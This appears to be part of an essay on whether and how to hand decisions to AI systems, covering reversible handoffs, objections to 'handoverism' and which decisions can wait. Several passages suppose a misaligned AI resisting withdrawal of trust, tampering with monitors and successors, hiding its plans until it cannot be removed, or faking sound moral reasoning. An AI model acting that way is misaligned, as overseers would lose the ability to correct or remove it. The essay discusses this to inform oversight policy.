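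### Taking a handoff back

A board that has handed over only decisions can take them back at its next meeting. The obstacles are mostly human, since staff may have forgotten how to do the work and rivals may have grown used to a pace that people can't match.

Taking back trust is harder because the system could resist. The company would have to withdraw the system's access, return to an older model or to human staff, and rebuild anything the system might have tampered with, including the monitors and any successor it trained. Greenblatt and Stastny want the AIs in charge to remain open to correction by some group of people or an institution that people run. An aligned system would help people take back control, but a misaligned one might hide its plans until nobody could remove it.

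The company should therefore prepare a way to reverse the handoff before it happens, and test it soon afterwards. Suppose people have a 60% chance of noticing that a handoff was a mistake. If they are 90% likely to be able to reverse it in the first three months, but only 30% likely after two years, their chance of both noticing and reversing it falls from 54% to 18%. The board could give the system authority that expires every three months unless the directors renew it. It could also keep a human team that makes some of the decisions unaided, and an older system, which the new one can't alter, ready to take over.

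Some handoffs are useful only if nobody can reverse them. In Plan A, once people are very certain that AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they hand over what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Human leaders would still decide day-to-day policy, but an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. If a president could easily take this power back, so could a coup leader, and a rival state would have little reason to rely on the arrangement. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A's cautious decade as "keeping the whole thing reversible". That describes the years before 2040 better than the handover itself, which would need much stronger evidence of alignment than any earlier step.

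### Should people hand over at all?

Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger, argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on morality. Human governments have often been badly wrong about moral questions, and an AI that reasoned about them more carefully might do less harm. But acting on his proposal would require a way to tell which AIs reason well about morality. That is among the hardest things to check, because an AI that had only learned to sound thoughtful could pass for one that was.

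In the discussion of *AI 2040*, several people considered acting on what a person would want after much longer thought. One participant said he had often heard the objection that someone who had reflected for a thousand years might be so alien that their present self would not want to be bound by the result. He suggested asking instead what that future self would do if it were trying to help the present one. An AI that reflected on behalf of everyone would face the same objection from billions of people.

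Other critics object even to a handover that would work well. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic believed humanity might eventually need to cede certain decisions to superintelligent AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* reports that Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, opposed the idea, and that Anthropic disputed the portrayal.

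Amodei rejected the idea in a long reply, which thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes in full. He says that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination even if it is true, and that the same argument applies to government by AI. More accurate AIs would not answer this objection. Adelstein's supporters would have to argue either that good results can outweigh self-government, or that voters could legitimately choose to hand decisions over to AI and later change their minds.

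Amodei accepts that AIs will do larger tasks by themselves, such as designing a drug from start to finish. He makes an exception for building successors, repeating that Anthropic does not expect Claude to be able to build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding. That rules out the last phase of the roadmap for now, but the statement does not specify what evidence would change the company's view.

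Thezvi also opposes what he calls "handoverism", but thinks that its opponents have no real alternative. Boaz Barak, for instance, wants people to keep control by using monitored, aligned AIs to hold back misaligned ones. Thezvi points out that this requires a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan Thezvi knows of that avoids a handover and is less doomed than one. If he is right, a company that promises both superintelligence and lasting human control should have to explain how it will keep humans in control.

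### Which decisions can wait

Many of these decisions can wait, and better advisers might help with them later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI that speeds up research to compress perhaps a century of technological progress into a few years. That progress could bring new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that depend on AI, races for resources in space, and digital beings whose interests might count morally. They argue that people can't always leave such problems to future AI systems, because some of the important choices will be hard to reverse and will come in quick succession.

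Whether a decision can wait depends on whether good advice will arrive before events settle the matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 60% chance of choosing well now and an 85% chance in three years, with a better adviser. If there is a 20% risk that events will settle the question badly in the meantime, waiting gives a 68% chance of a good outcome and is the better choice. If that risk is above about 29%, deciding now is better.

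People can wait to decide how to divide the resources of distant galaxies. Greenblatt and Stastny would keep such long-run questions of value in human hands even after full deference, so a handoff need not settle them. The timing of superintelligence could also become a question that can wait. Astral Codex Ten argues that delay is much less risky once aligned AIs guard against war and cheating, and that people should therefore give the AIs until 2100 if they want that long to be sure of their work.

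Other decisions must be made early because they determine who will be able to choose later. Before the first very capable AIs exist, someone must decide whose orders they will follow. Permanent commitments may need rules at about the same time. In the *AI 2040* discussion, one reader expected religious believers to tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful for life as soon as the assistants could do it, and expected others to copy them to show loyalty. People can decide whether such instructions should be revocable without knowing which religion is true, but the decision might come too late if millions of people have already given them.

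Governments also need to prepare the means of pausing before they decide to pause. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology that would let the United States and China monitor each other's data centres needs one or two years of preparation. If governments start on it only when their advisers tell them to pause, a company with a six-month lead will lose that lead before the technology is ready.
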